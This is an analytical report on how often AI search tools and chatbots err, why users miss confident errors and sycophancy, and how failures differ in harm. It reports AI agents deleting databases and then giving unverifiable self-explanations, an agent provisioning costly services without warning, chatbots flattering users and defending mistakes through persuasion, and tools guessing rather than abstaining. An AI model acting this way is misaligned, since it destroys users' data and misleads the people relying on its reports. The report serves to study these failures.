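| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the paper also gives 1.8% as the share of GPT-5.1's links that were probably invented, which conflicts with the 0.6% in the table. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. Even a perfect link checker would have approved the tenant's link.

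A tool can catch her error only by comparing each claim with the passage cited for it. Researchers already automate this comparison. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) describes a benchmark called ALCE, which scores a citation by how far the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison, but on finished summaries, so their study can't show how many errors a built-in check would prevent. Such a check would have passed the glue advice, because the Reddit comment did recommend glue.

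Asking the model the same question twice catches different errors. It can expose a guess, which tends to change between attempts, as Kalai's three birthdays did. But if the model reads the same bad page both times, it will probably repeat the bad answer.

The remaining methods make a tool abstain more often. The simplest is to tell the model not to answer when the evidence is missing. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tried this in a small test with older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped making up answers but also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Developers can also reward abstention during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

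Moon tried having separate software decide whether to show the model's answer. The software asked the model whether its answer was true, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and showed the answer only if the probability exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, this worked better than telling the model that it could abstain. But when Moon set up the software with one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse than that instruction at a threshold of 75%. This is a problem for AI search, because people ask it about all kinds of subjects.

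Google can also abstain by showing no summary. It says it shows AI Overviews only where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", according to Xu and colleagues. They saw summaries for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions, with lower rates for politically sensitive subjects. Google doesn't publish its criteria, so outsiders can't tell how often it withholds a summary because the answer is doubtful rather than because the subject is sensitive.

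## How often AI search is wrong, and what the errors lead to

Published error rates for AI search range from about 4% to more than 60%. Most of the difference comes from what the testers asked and what they counted as an error, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

### Eight search tools and 1,600 excerpts

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes the test. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave every tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They ran 1,600 queries, 200 per tool, and graded the answers by hand.

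Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT Search gave wrong answers about 134 of its 200 articles, but it expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered.

The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more articles right than their free counterparts but also more wrong, because they declined to answer less often. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, a tool that declined every query would score zero. ChatGPT Search would average −0.34, even if the 66 answers it didn't get wrong were all fully correct.

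Finding an article from an excerpt is harder for these tools than most of what people ask them. Only one article is right, whereas many pages could answer a question about how long a landlord may keep a deposit. AI search often rewrites a request into new searches, which can lose the exact wording that identifies an excerpt. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The grading covered the link as well as the article. Even when Grok 3 identified the right article, it often made up the link, and 154 citations from its 200 queries led to error pages.

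But the task was easy for an ordinary search engine. The researchers used only excerpts whose source appeared in Google's first three results, and a tool that couldn't find the source could have reported that. The test is therefore good evidence that these tools guessed when their searches failed, but a poor estimate of how often they misled people with everyday questions. The researchers ran each query only once, and the tools' makers have since released newer models.

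### News questions in 18 countries

A larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), used questions that news audiences had asked. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

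| Type of problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any type | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The 45% includes answers that gave no source for a true statement or left out something a reader needed to know, as well as false answers. Gemini also raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. All four had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18% to 22%.

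Even the 20% figure depends on what a journalist considers significant. The raters may have been strict, because they worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants were summarising, and the EBU used the results to call for action by regulators. But many of the errors were plain. More than a month after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems in those quotations, and Perplexity made up or altered three in one answer about a strike by refuse collectors.

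The rate of significant issues also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll had changed from day to day, so the assistants could find several figures that had each been correct at some point.

In the tests, ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the broadcasters were still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the tests.

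### Google's summaries and Perplexity's links in 2026

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two tests, Google moved the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Both rounds covered 4,326 searches using questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. Oumi used one language model to check whether each summary answered the question correctly, and a second to check whether the linked passages supported every claim in the summary.

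Google's AI summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the newspaper's article. But the linked sources did not fully support 37% of the correct summaries in October and 56% in February. Oumi found that only 39% of the February summaries were both correct and fully supported.

One summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. The summary linked to a Facebook page that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. In another case, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but reported that there was no record of his induction.

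Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. A spokesperson complained in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that the study "uses one AI to grade another". Oumi replied that people had checked a sample of the judgements by hand, though the sample it mentions has only 25 summaries. It added that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original scores on Google's corrected version of the benchmark.

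Google's better point is that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for. Its questions are difficult, so the 9% error rate could be too high for ordinary searches. But the rate could also be too low, because the judge checked only the answer to the question, and a summary could pass with a mistake in its other sentences.

The Times article also reports that Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own tests. The 9% figure comes from a different test, so comparing the two gives only a rough measure of how much retrieval helps. Even specialist products with retrieval make errors. Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

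In the newest test of Perplexity, Haus Research checked 1,826 citations attached to factual claims about 210 technology companies, according to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026). In 34.7% of cases, the cited page either would not open or contained none of the figures in the claim. Citations about who runs a company had the lowest pass rate, 44.3%. The test graded only the links, and a claim can be true even if its link fails, so this is not an error rate for Perplexity's answers.

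### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | When | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJR, eight tools | February 2025 | Wrong details or link for an article | More than 60% of answers |
| EBU, four assistants | May–June 2025 | Any significant issue | 45% of answers |
| EBU, four assistants | May–June 2025 | Significant inaccuracy | 20% of answers |
| Oumi, AI Overviews | February 2026 | Wrong answer to the question | 9% of answers |
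| Oumi, AI Overviews | February 2026 | Claim not supported by the linked passage | 33% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews | March–April 2026 | Claim not supported by the cited page | 11% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews | March–April 2026 | Claim in conflict with the cited page | 4% of claims |
| The AI Downside, Perplexity | Published September 2026 | Dead link, or page without the figures | 35% of citations |

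The last column mixes answers, claims and citations, and the choice of unit alone can turn a low error rate into a high one. Suppose a summary makes five claims, each with an independent 11% chance of lacking support. The chance that at least one lacks support is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44%. Two testers checking the same set of such summaries could therefore both be right if one reported that 11% of claims were unsupported and the other that 44% of summaries contained at least one unsupported claim.

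Oumi found three times as many unsupported claims in AI Overviews as Xu and colleagues did, although the two studies took place within a few months of each other. The studies defined support differently. When a link pointed to a particular passage, Oumi compared the claim with that passage, so a claim supported two paragraphs further down would have counted as unsupported. Xu and colleagues compared claims with the cited pages. They also used popular searches, while Oumi used difficult trivia. Oumi's figure is more relevant to readers who look only at the highlighted passage, and the lower figure is more relevant to those who read the whole page.

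Neither figure measures how often Google misinforms people. A claim can be true even if the linked page doesn't support it, and a wrong answer can match its source, as the pizza recipe with glue did. The share of answers that are wrong is closest to what most users would want to know, but testers can measure it only for questions with a known answer. That excludes many of the questions people most need help with, such as whether a symptom is serious.

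### From a rate to a number of wrong answers

Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so even a low error rate produces many errors. TechSpot reports more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. Both figures come from the same study, but they differ because the first seems to assume that every search produces a summary, and the second that about half do.

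Xu and colleagues saw summaries on only 13.7% of the searches they ran. With an error rate of 9%, the three assumptions give these results.

| Searches with a summary | Wrong summaries a year | Wrong summaries an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 62 billion | 7 million |

If the error rate for everyday searches is 1%, the figure in the last row falls to about 780,000 an hour. These numbers are only illustrative because nobody outside Google knows what share of searches show a summary or the error rate for typical searches. They also count wrong answers, not people misled. Many users never read the summary, and many errors concern details such as the year a museum opened. As The Decoder points out, the study didn't test whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, which also contain many errors.

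### Better answers, but mixed results for links

Tests that measured the same thing twice mostly found improvement. In the BBC's part of the 2025 study, 37% of answers had a significant issue, down from 51% in an earlier round in December 2024. The samples were small (362 answers, then 237), but a fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in significant inaccuracies, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants, so the two rounds didn't test quite the same products.

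Google's accuracy in Oumi's tests rose from 85% to 91% in four months, which cut its wrong answers by about two-fifths. This gain is more convincing because Oumi used the same thousands of questions both times. Google has since released newer models, which may well do better.

The evidence on links is mixed. In the BBC's comparison, the share of answers with significant sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The number of answers without a direct link to a source fell from 25 in the first round to one in the second. In AI Overviews, however, the links supported correct answers less often after the change of model. This may be because a better model adds more facts from its training to the summary, whether or not they appear in the retrieved pages. That would make the answer more accurate but its links less useful,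 and a user who wanted to check the answer would have to search again.

By 2025, assistants had also almost stopped refusing to answer questions about the news. They refused only 17 of the broadcasters' 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU cites a similar finding by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. In NewsGuard's tests, chatbots failed to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. NewsGuard blamed this change for an increase in false answers about the news. Some of the earlier refusals were unhelpful, since a chatbot without search couldn't discuss recent events at all. But a tool that always answers has to be right more often to keep the number of errors the same.

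### Invented cases in court

Courts keep the best public record of what happens when people rely on these answers, because a judge who finds an invented case often writes about it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases made up by ChatGPT, which could not search the web when they prepared it. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most of them involved people representing themselves.

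That count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

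He may be right, but the most recent quarters are also the least complete. The fourth quarter still had more than five weeks left, and at the same pace it would end at about 200. Cases can take time to reach the database, so the later totals may rise. Lawyers may also have become more careful after three years of publicity and fines. An invented case is the easiest error to prove, since anyone can search for it and find nothing. If newer tools instead cite real cases for things those cases don't establish, fewer of the errors will be noticed.

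Charlotin doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. The database's 2,334 cases are a tiny number compared with the documents that courts receive. But it contains only errors that somebody noticed and a court mentioned, and its coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

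The total also doesn't measure errors by AI search specifically. People caught with invented material were most often using chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and those chatbots may not have searched the web. One recent English case probably did involve search. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 decision called *R v J*, which does not exist. The Guardian understands that the case came from an AI answer during an internet search, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026).

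A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the error only in October, when the Crown Prosecution Service disclosed the document and they looked for the case. The prosecutor then explained that she had meant a real decision from 2009, but the lawyers argued that her legal points weren't in that one either. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" and found that the error made no difference to the outcome. They had considered her legal points separately and rejected the criticisms of them.

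False citations often waste people's time more than they hurt the case. In one US case described by AFP, the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his request. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. Another judge, Linda Kevins of New York, complained that such errors waste the court's time and the other side's money, and can harm the reputation of judges named as authors of invented opinions.

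The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes one of them, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented.

### Consultants' reports, research papers and health answers

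Outside the courts, invented sources often reach readers before anyone checks them. For example, Deloitte's A$440,000 report for the Australian government contained invented references. The client was paying for expert research, so it had little reason to look up every reference. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported that a publication by KPMG, another large consultancy, was full of hallucinations.

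These reports, like the court cases, are only weak evidence about AI search, because a list of references can look the same whether a model retrieved pages and garbled them or wrote the whole list from memory.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from four large collections and found a sharp rise in non-existent references after language models came into wide use. Its conservative estimate is 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. They were spread thinly over many papers, and were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams and early-career researchers. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Later researchers may copy the rest, and AI search tools may retrieve the papers and repeat the invented references.

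In the broadcasters' study, a BBC tester asked Copilot, "Should I be worried about the bird flu". Copilot said, among other things, that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and it linked to a BBC article from 2006. The article was real, and the claim had presumably been true when the BBC published it. Someone who believed it in 2025 might have expected a vaccine that wasn't coming.

Google removed some AI Overviews on health after an investigation found dangerous flaws in them, according to a summary in Feedbagel's *Analysis Finds Google's AI Overviews Serve Misinformation at Massive Scale*. The removal suggests that the answers were bad, but it doesn't show how many people followed them. An opposing lawyer gains by exposing an invented court case, but a person who searches for a symptom at home usually has nobody with a similar incentive to check the answer. A wrong answer about health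 can therefore cause harm that no database records.

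## Why users miss confident errors and agreeable answers

In the three invented cases, nothing on the user's screen looked like a failure. The tenant, the warehouse worker and the translator could have found the failure only by checking another source, such as the housing act or a log of deleted files, and they had no obvious reason to do so.

### Confident errors look like correct answers

Developers can often use a model's internal probabilities to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, but users normally see only the words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches users. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States answers from three models that are now old. In the first experiment, participants saw each answer with the model's usual explanation and estimated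 the chance that the answer was right.

Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they would be more confident in the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Participants were more confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation than when it came with only a statement of the model's confidence. But the long explanations didn't make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

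People may do better with everyday questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Most participants also knew little about the subjects, though the same is true of many people who ask an AI tool about the law. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Overruling it didn't help, because they knew too little to choose better. They were right on 33% of those questions, and the model was right on 39%.

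In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI. Participants relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether those answers were right or wrong.

Citations can have a similar effect even if nobody reads them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which 4,927 US adults judged search answers on subjects such as how often adults need vaccines. Participants trusted AI answers more when they had links, and invented or broken links raised trust as much as valid ones.

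Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot whatever they liked. The researchers attached zero, one or five citations to the answers, and for some participants they used random links from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with no links. Five citations were no more persuasive than one. Random links may have done worse here than invented ones did in Li and Aral's experiment because readers can quickly see that an address is about an unrelated subject.

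### How rarely people open the sources

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, the centre tracked the browsing of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches.

| What the user did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
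| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some users may have seen a different page in March. It also recorded at most three sources per summary. And Google may show summaries mainly for questions that people can settle without opening a page. To test this, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits, and found that people still clicked less when there was a summary.

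A newer experiment shows that the summaries cause much of the difference. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited about a thousand US Chrome users and recorded their searches for two weeks. A browser extension hid the AI summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites, and 72% of these searches ended without an outside click. When the extension hid the summary, the average was 0.61 and the share without an outside click was 54%. Hiding them did not change how satisfied people were with their searches, and almost nobody noticed the summaries were missing. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the summaries attracted about 8% of all clicks.

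A user who never leaves the results page can't find out that a cited page doesn't contain the claim. The experiment didn't test whether people who opened more pages ended up better informed, though, and someone who doesn't click isn't necessarily careless, since many searches are for trivial facts. As many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026, including those without a summary, ended without a click to a public website, according to an analysis cited in UCLA Anderson Review.

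Users rarely check citations, even when checking takes almost no effort. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants could see a citation's address by moving the mouse over its number. They checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. They also had less trust in the answers they checked, either because they were already doubtful when they checked or because seeing the address made them doubtful. Li and Aral similarly found that people who trusted AI answers more spent less time evaluating them.

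### When the person flattered is also the judge

The tenant can check a legal deadline against the act, but the warehouse worker has to judge whether praise of his own work is deserved, and he would like it to be. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate a reply that takes their side more highly than one that doesn't, so users can mistake a sycophantic answer for a helpful one.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice when a chatbot agrees with their mistakes. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the first, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, wasted more time on unhelpful advice and got worse results. Yet 71% saw no difference between the two chatbots, and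 on average the students rated them equally helpful and reliable. The corrective chatbot was also friendly, so its tone would not have revealed the difference. The study was small, but it had an objective measure of performance, which is missing when someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel or a business idea.

People may rate a chatbot lower for resisting them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, wrote instructions that made one model more or less sycophantic. They tested each version with a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first still gave the right answer at the end 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version and 9% for the most sycophantic one. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest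 for respect and satisfaction, and did not rate the most sycophantic version significantly differently from the default.

This shows that users' ratings can fail to reveal even an extreme difference in how easily a chatbot gives in. It doesn't show that people prefer false answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and participants may have disliked how the accurate version expressed disagreement.

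Some users do become suspicious. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who looked for flattering words, compared several chatbots, or submitted deliberately flawed reasoning to see whether the chatbot would praise that too. Submitting flawed reasoning is a good test. If the warehouse worker put an obvious mistake into his equation and the chatbot still called it a striking insight, he would know not to trust the praise.

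Suspicion alone may not protect users, though. Chandra and colleagues point out that Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, another user caught in a delusional spiral, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic, but their spirals continued.

Warnings have a similar weakness. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Another version added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

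The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes what people think of the chatbot but not how understood they feel, and that people may believe flattery works only on others.

The contrast in the paper's title is less certain than it sounds. The stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the smallest effects on trust. These results are consistent with both no effect and a reduction of about 0.2. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and the data can't rule out one that large, so the result is inconclusive. There is clearer evidence that the most detailed warning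 did not make people noticeably more willing to apologise or make amends.

### What an agent's confession can establish

An agent usually gives the first account of its own work. If that account omits a deletion, the user may have no other sign that it happened. Unsupported claims of this kind were common in the GitHub bug reports. Chatbots can also be wrong about their own abilities. Wang and colleagues describe how Snapchat's My AI told a user it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's.

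After an agent causes serious damage, users often ask it why, and the answer can read like a confession. The model generates this answer from the record of the session, so it can often report correctly which command it ran. But the record doesn't contain the computation that led to that choice, and any reasoning the model wrote out at the time may not reflect the actual cause.

A stated motive, such as the Replit agent's claim that it panicked, may therefore be only what a person would have said in that situation. The question can also influence the answer. If a user asks why the agent ignored an instruction, a sycophantic model may agree that it ignored the instruction even when the instruction was no longer in the text it was working from.

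The confessions in the best-known cases therefore mix statements that someone can check with statements that nobody can.

| What the agent wrote | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 had destroyed the website's database | The state of the database, which showed that this was true |
| The PocketOS agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | A log could show whether it looked up the volume first, but not what it "believed" |
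| The Replit agent had run a particular database command | The record of commands |
| The Replit agent had panicked | No ordinary log |
| The Replit agent's user could not restore the data | An attempt to restore it, which succeeded |

Even a complete log from the software around the model shows only what happened and in what order. To find the cause, engineers could restore the session to the moment before the deletion and run it many times in a safe copy, changing one thing at a time. If the agent deleted the data in most runs with a certain error message and in hardly any without it, that would be much better evidence of the cause than the agent's own explanation.

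### Why rare errors reduce checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people whose job was to check automated recommendations came to approve them without really examining them. The better a system performs, the less prepared its supervisor is to take over. In one incident they describe, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a fatal 37-minute trip.

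Some of this is habit, but checking less can also be reasonable. Checking takes time, and Axios notes that it can use up the hours that an AI tool saves. A check is worth making when

error rate × loss × chance of catching the error > cost of checking

The loss here is the harm an error does if nobody catches it in time. Suppose that loss is 100, a check catches 80% of errors, and the effort of each check counts as 2 on the same scale.

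| Error rate | Loss from an error | Expected saving from a check | Cost of the check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 3 | 100 | 26.7 | 2 | Yes |
| One in 50 | 100 | 1.6 | 2 | No |
| One in 50 | 10,000 | 160 | 2 | Yes |

If an error causes a loss of 100, checking is worthwhile until errors are rarer than one in 40; for a loss of 10,000, that threshold is one in 4,000. A user who rightly skips checking a film's release date should therefore still check a drug dose from the same tool.

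Better tools can reduce the total harm even when users stop catching the errors that remain. In a hypothetical set of 3,000 answers, each uncaught error causes a loss of 100 and each check a loss of 2. If one answer in three is wrong and the user checks them all, catching 80% of the errors, 200 of the 1,000 errors get through and the total loss is 26,000, including 6,000 from the checks. If one answer in 50 is wrong and the user checks none, all 60 errors get through, but the total loss is only 6,000.

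People don't know a tool's error rate, so they estimate it from the mistakes they have noticed. Those who rarely check will tend to think the tool is more accurate than it is, and then check even less. The average error rate can also mislead, because a tool that is wrong once in 50 answers overall might be wrong once in three about local housing law.

The chance of catching the error matters as much as the error rate. If the warehouse worker checks the chatbot's praise by rereading his equation, he may have a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Even if the praise is wrong one time in three and the loss is 100, the expected saving is only 0.33, too little to justify the effort of rereading, so he needs a better check. When an agent has permission to delete files, the user has to check the command before it runs, because a later check can prevent only the losses that are still reversible.

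Employers also influence how much people check AI output. According to a March 2026 paper cited by Axios, service workers neglected to check it mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

### What helps people catch errors

Researchers have tested several aids, but they have measured different things.

| Aid | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that matches the model's confidence | People judged better which answers were right | Their own answers did not improve |
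| Coloured highlighting of doubtful text | People trusted AI answers less | The study did not measure how many errors they caught |
| Clickable sources | People relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones | Few people open sources in everyday use |
| Telling a conflict from the other side | A default model backed both sides in 25% of cases | The test did not involve users |
| A second chatbot or an outside person | Individual successes | Both can miss the same error |

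Steyvers and colleagues had models open their explanations by stating that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' confidence was closer to the true accuracy, but they did no better on the multiple-choice questions. Users who know an answer is doubtful still don't know the right one. Outside an experiment they could look it up, so honest wording may be more useful than this result suggests.

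Li and Aral marked doubtful passages in orange and, in one version, also marked confident passages in green. Trust fell with both versions. They conclude that people trust AI answers less when they can see the model's confidence, whether high or low. But no participant saw green alone, so the orange passages could explain the whole drop. The finding still suggests that a company that marks doubtful passages may lose users to one that doesn't.

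Kim and colleagues' result for clickable sources seems to conflict with Li and Aral's finding that even invented links raise trust, probably because the participants had different tasks. Kim and colleagues' participants were trying to answer questions correctly, so they had a reason to open the links. Li and Aral's participants only had to say how credible an answer seemed. Sources probably help people who are already trying to check an answer and reassure everyone else.

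Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Software that pointed out contradictions might help, but only three of the experiment's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

Users can easily test a chatbot for sycophancy by asking the opposite question. Naveed and Fain took 1,591 conflicts from Reddit and gave the model each story twice, once from each person's point of view. In 392 cases, the default version told both people that they were not in the wrong. Seeing both answers would show a user that the verdict depended on who was telling the story, though in some quarrels neither side may be at fault. The version told to put accuracy first still backed both sides 19% of the time. A consistent verdict is a little reassuring, but it could still be wrong.

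A second chatbot can expose an error when it disagrees with the first, as Gemini eventually did for Brooks. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because both models may have learned from the same text or retrieved the same bad page. Arguing with the first chatbot can make matters worse. In a Harvard study described by Axios, consultants from Boston Consulting Group challenged an AI's mistakes, and the harder they pushed, the more the model used flattery and other methods of persuasion to defend its answer.

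An outside person has no such answer to defend, but someone who talks to an agreeable chatbot may become less inclined to ask other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title is its main finding, compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as evidence that sycophantic AI makes people less satisfied with their real social lives.

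The outside person also has to check the right thing, and even experts can fail to do so. Axios reports that *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth, contained several invented or misattributed quotations. Benj Edwards, a reporter who covered AI, lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI had made up. People who write about AI for a living know that models invent things, but they still have to find the recording or ask the person to learn whether a quotation is real.

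## How severity and recovery differ between the three failures

Noticing a failure late does more damage in some cases than in others. A wrong opening date for a museum is as easy to correct next year as today. But a deleted file may be gone for good after 30 days, and someone who wrongly believes for months that they have made a great discovery may quit their job over it before a friend steps in.

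| Question | Deleted data | Harmful agreement | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the harm? | From an hour's work to a company's records | From a worse quarrel to psychosis or death | Usually trivial, but occasionally serious for someone's money, legal position or health |
| How soon does someone notice? | Within minutes if the data is in daily use, after weeks or months if it isn't | Often after weeks, when somebody else steps in | When someone checks the answer or acts on it, and often never |
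| Can anyone stop it midway? | Rarely, because a deletion takes seconds or minutes | At any message, but the user seldom wants to | At any time before someone acts on it |
| What can people restore? | Everything, if a recent separate copy survives | Beliefs and some relationships, but not lost time or a life | The answer at once, its consequences only in part |
| Who bears the loss? | The owner of the data and the owner's customers | The user, the family and sometimes a stranger | The user, or the person the answer is about |

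Wang and colleagues point out that neither public incident database records whether anyone could undo a failure's outcome, or who bore the loss. The table's entries therefore come from individual cases and experiments, and some have important exceptions.

### Where single cases break the pattern

People notice a deletion quickly because they miss the data, but an agent's other mistakes can stay hidden for much longer. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who told Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and duplicated services that the developer already had. It gave no warning about the cost. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a set-up that should have cost about $30.

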